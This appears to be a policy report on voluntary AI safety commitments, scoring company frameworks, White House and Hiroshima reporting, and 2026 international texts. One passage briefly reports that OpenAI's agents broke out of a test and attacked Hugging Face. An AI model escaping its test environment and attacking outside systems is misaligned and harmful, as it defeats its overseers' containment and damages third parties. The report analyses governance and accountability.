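The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that most frameworks consist of "if-then" commitments. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, for instance in helping to make a biological weapon, the company must add certain safeguards. The value of such a commitment depends on how well that level is defined and how strong the safeguards are.

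*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found 12 AI companies' safety frameworks weak. It scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The assessment is strict, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best practice already adopted by any of the 12 companies on each criterion. Companies could therefore close much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in use.

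Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" without tying them to a measurable condition. American nuclear regulators, by comparison, aim for less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unlisted dangers, and their plans for loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do.

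Oversight inside the companies was also weak. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like chief risk officer. This should be the easiest gap to close, since banks have had such jobs for decades.

### The promise to stop

The Seoul text's strongest promise was to stop if a model's risks stayed too high. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

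Anthropic's change drew the most criticism. The company has revised its framework many times since September 2023, and METR's *Published company policies* dates version 3.0 to February 2026. According to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. One reviewer thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

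The companies reasonably argue that a careful developer who stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But they could have made the same argument in May 2024, and the promise they signed then contains no exception for competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they would support a slowdown if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Nobody can yet provide the verification that this condition requires.

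### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier set of promises in more detail. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, sharing information and protecting model weights. The paper splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for an indicator only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

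The 16 companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, satisfied four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Security for model weights scored lowest. The paper gives two averages for it, 17% in the summary and 22.9% in the results, but only the lower one fits the other details. The 16 companies were scored on three indicators, for a possible total of 48 points. Eleven companies scored nothing, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored two points each. If the remaining two, Amazon and Google, scored one point each, the total is 8 out of 48, or 17%. An average of 22.9% would need 11 points, which would require Amazon or Google to have scored all three, and no company got full marks.

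A company that scored zero here may still be well protected against theft. Some of the companies hardly develop their own models, and others may have good reasons not to disclose their defences. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, but half of them got their points automatically because they made no models that produce either.

One indicator has clearly improved since the end of 2024, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. Google DeepMind and Microsoft announced testing agreements in May 2026, so at least four of the 16 companies would now qualify.

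### The first Hiroshima reports

The OECD has run a reporting system for the G7's Hiroshima code since February 2025. Companies fill in a standard questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. It released 19 reports at first, and the first round eventually brought in 25, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

The participants included telecoms companies, consultancies and universities, so the number is less impressive than it sounds. Of the nine leading developers that the Future of Life Institute follows, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reported. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The other three are Chinese, and China is not in the G7.

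The OECD (2025) found that many of the companies that did report were developing more sophisticated ways to assess and reduce risk, such as having testers attack their models. This finding relies on the companies' own descriptions. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that listing a company does not endorse or certify it. A second version of the questionnaire is meant to bring in more organisations, which would widen the coverage but not make the answers easier to check.

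### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model in the world, on 25 March 2025. Anyone could use it for free, but Google published nothing about its safety tests that day. On 3 April the head of product for Gemini explained that the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*. Google published a short report, called a model card, later in April.

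In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by PauseAI (2025), which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. They cited the Seoul commitments to test models before deployment, be open about the process and disclose governments' role in it. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). But the institute received the model only after its release, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, a forum post that quotes TIME magazine.

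The late access was probably not a breach, because the Seoul text calls for outside evaluators only "as appropriate" and asks companies to say how governments are involved "if at all". The complaint about openness is stronger, because millions of people could use the model for weeks before they could read anything about its tests, and calling a model experimental does not deter misuse.

No one was responsible for deciding who was right. Asked about the case in July 2025, the British government said it expected "all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements" and was discussing the frameworks with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). The EU Code's fixed deadline for a full report would have made the argument much shorter, because a bare model card after several weeks would have been late. But that deadline entitles officials to the report,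 not the public, on whose behalf the lawmakers were asking.

### How governments scored

The G20 and G7 Research Groups, both based at the University of Toronto, assess whether leaders do what they promise at summits. They give each member +1 for complying with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failing to comply. They then average the scores and convert the average, S, into a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1).

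The G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* gives G20 members a score of +0.40, or 70%, on 13 priority commitments from the 2024 Rio summit. The commitments cover many subjects besides AI. A score of 70% does not mean that members did 70% of what they promised. A commitment would score 70% if 8 of 20 members complied fully and the other 12 partly, or if 14 complied fully and 6 did nothing.

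The G7's scores for keeping its commitments on digital technology and AI are higher. The G7 Research Group's *G7 France* reports 97% for commitments made in 2023, 94% for those made in 2024, and 83% by December 2025 for those made that year. The 2025 score is based on six commitments. Scott reports in *G7 France* that G7 leaders made 70 commitments on these subjects that year, about 47 of them on AI.

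The record does not show that governments are more reliable than companies. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) examined an AI commitment that begins with a promise to "work together", which a government can keep by sending someone to a meeting. Governments never delivered the thresholds for severe risk that they had planned in Seoul, which would have been much harder.

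### Does more disclosure mean less risk?

Nearly all of this evidence measures what companies disclose. It can show that a company published a framework, that the framework names an executive who can stop a release, or that a later version is weaker than an earlier one. Disclosure is useful because outsiders can hold a company only to promises they can read. But a company could score well for an excellent framework that it ignored, and would get no credit for superb security that it never mentioned. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it does not grade the protection of model weights because companies reveal so little about it.

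The choice of indicators also matters. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a company's leaders and staff endorsed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. That indicator measures their opinions, not whether they kept a promise.

OpenAI's record shows that a company can behave much worse or better than its disclosures suggest. It had the top score in the White House study, and in the summer of 2026 the institute's reviewers ranked it first for assessing risk. A few weeks later, its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had also told the institute that no written policy required it to notify any outside body of an incident, yet it told the public about the attack within days.

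One accident cannot show that the frameworks failed, since there might have been more without them. To find out whether risk fell, researchers would need counts of near misses over time, results of attempted break-ins, and records of releases that a company delayed or cancelled because of its framework. Hardly anyone outside the companies has this information. Even with it, separating the effect of a promise from what a company would have done anyway would be hard. Anthropic, for example, published its first framework eight months before the Seoul summit.

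### The main texts compared

The last column of the table uses the five grades of adoption, from proposed to legally binding.

| Text | Backers | Main demands | Who checks | Legal force | Grade of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and G20 principles, 2019 | 47 jurisdictions; G20 leaders | Safe and trustworthy AI of every kind | Nobody | None | Agreed by all members |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | G7 | Testing, incident sharing, weight security | Companies report on themselves | None | Agreed by all members; partly in operation |
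| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Shared science, national policies | Nobody | None | Endorsed by some states |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries, EU | Thresholds for severe risks, including loss of control | Nobody | None | Endorsed by some states |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Frameworks, testing, stopping if risk is too high | Nobody | None | Partly in operation |
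| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | AI that respects human rights | Parties report to one another | Binding after five ratifications | Endorsed by some states |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | Access, openness, jobs | Nobody | None | Endorsed by some states |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | EU; most large Western developers | Testing, outside evaluators, incident deadlines, security | EU AI Office | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | In operation; the law behind it is binding |
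| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Access, skills, voluntary measures | Nobody | None | Endorsed by some states |
| G7 Évian statement, June 2026 | G7 | Studies of risks to finance and cybersecurity | Nobody | None | Agreed by all members |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | 38 founding members, led by China | Coordinated rules, help for poorer countries | No known checks | Treaty; no known duties for developers | Endorsed by some states |
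| G20 innovation texts, September 2026 | G20 members at Chapel Hill | Innovation; new rules only for gaps | Nobody | None | Agreed by the members present |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | 26 countries | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports, perhaps a new institution | Independent evaluators; perhaps the institution | None | Endorsed by some states |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | Warnings about AI incidents | Nobody | None | Agreed by both; no sign of use |
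| Paris declaration, November 2026 | 9 governments, 9 companies | Shutdown mechanisms, published test results | Outside evaluators "where appropriate" | None | Endorsed by some states |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned 2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Standards for testing and incident reports | Certified auditors | None | Proposed |
| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Britain | Human control, disclosure, independent checks | Independent experts | None planned | Proposed |

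### What is new in 2026

The biggest change is that most of the safety proposals from the autumn of 2026 give outsiders some role in checking. Until 2025, companies reported on themselves or nobody checked at all. The leaders' call is the first text in the table to link testing of frontier models to an international institution that could help with verification. It is also the first in which national leaders asked for "mandatory" testing. The Hiroshima code had called for much the same tests, but as good practice.

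The subject of loss of control appeared in the Bletchley and Seoul texts but not in the summit texts of 2025 and early 2026. By the end of 2026 it had returned in the leaders' call, Britain's first guardrail and Xi Jinping's speeches.

American support for shared AI oversight has weakened since 2025. In 2023 and 2024 the United States signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts and the Council of Europe's treaty, and hosted the launch of the network of AI safety institutes. Since 2025 it has argued against any new oversight body and stayed out of the Paris statement, the leaders' call and the Paris declaration. It accepted the New Delhi and G20 texts, which include no commitments for frontier developers. The main exception to this shift is the incident channel with China. The United States tests models more at home than before, but it is much less willing to test them under shared rules.

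Some of its companies have gone further than their government. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris declaration, and the United States did not.

The 2026 texts repeat some earlier mistakes. After studying the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, aimed at the right companies and open to public verification. The 2026 texts do best at targeting the right companies, since most apply only to frontier developers. They are hardly more precise than earlier commitments. "Sufficient" access in the leaders' call and "quick" reporting in the Manchester Compact are still undefined. The Paris signatories accepted independent evaluation "where appropriate", almost the same wording that made the Gemini dispute impossible to settle. They did better on verification, agreeing to publish test results in a common format.

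### Do voluntary texts lead to binding ones?

Supporters of voluntary agreements often defend them as a first step. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", as Tech Monitor reported.

Safety frameworks are the best example of voluntary commitments leading to binding rules. Anthropic voluntarily published the first one in September 2023, and the Seoul commitments spread the idea to other companies. In 2025, the EU's Code made a framework part of the standard way to comply with the AI Act, and California's SB 53 required large developers to publish one. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Because companies were already using frameworks, lawmakers did not have to invent the idea and companies could hardly call it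 unworkable.

Incident reporting has also moved from a voluntary commitment to a legal requirement. The Hiroshima code only asked developers to share information. California now gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's law gives them 72 hours. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

However, a law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework also gives the company a reason to promise less. About five months after California passed its law, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. The timing does not prove a connection, and competition alone could explain the change. The EU partly avoids the incentive to promise less by setting minimum contents for a framework and letting officials challenge it.

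Companies were supposed to follow the White House commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but more than three years later, Congress has passed no such law. President Biden's executive order on AI, which bound government agencies, did not outlast his presidency, while the voluntary commitments stayed in place with nobody monitoring them. Such commitments can make a law less likely, because a government that wants to avoid regulating can cite them as proof that something is being done.

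The two cases differ mainly in whether a legislature wanted to act. California and the EU wanted to and drew on the voluntary texts, while Congress did not, and the White House commitments set no deadline for it to act. Companies also seem to respond to whether legislatures act. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European compliance dates approached, whereas the eight that missed the Paris deadline faced no penalty.

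No voluntary international text on AI has yet become law. The G20 AI principles are the oldest candidate, and six years after adopting them, the leaders were still only reaffirming them, in South Africa in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*. No international legislature exists to turn a voluntary text into law, so governments would have to write the next step into the text itself, such as a date for deciding whether to negotiate a treaty. Neither the leaders' call nor the Manchester Compact, as Britain has described it so far, includes one.
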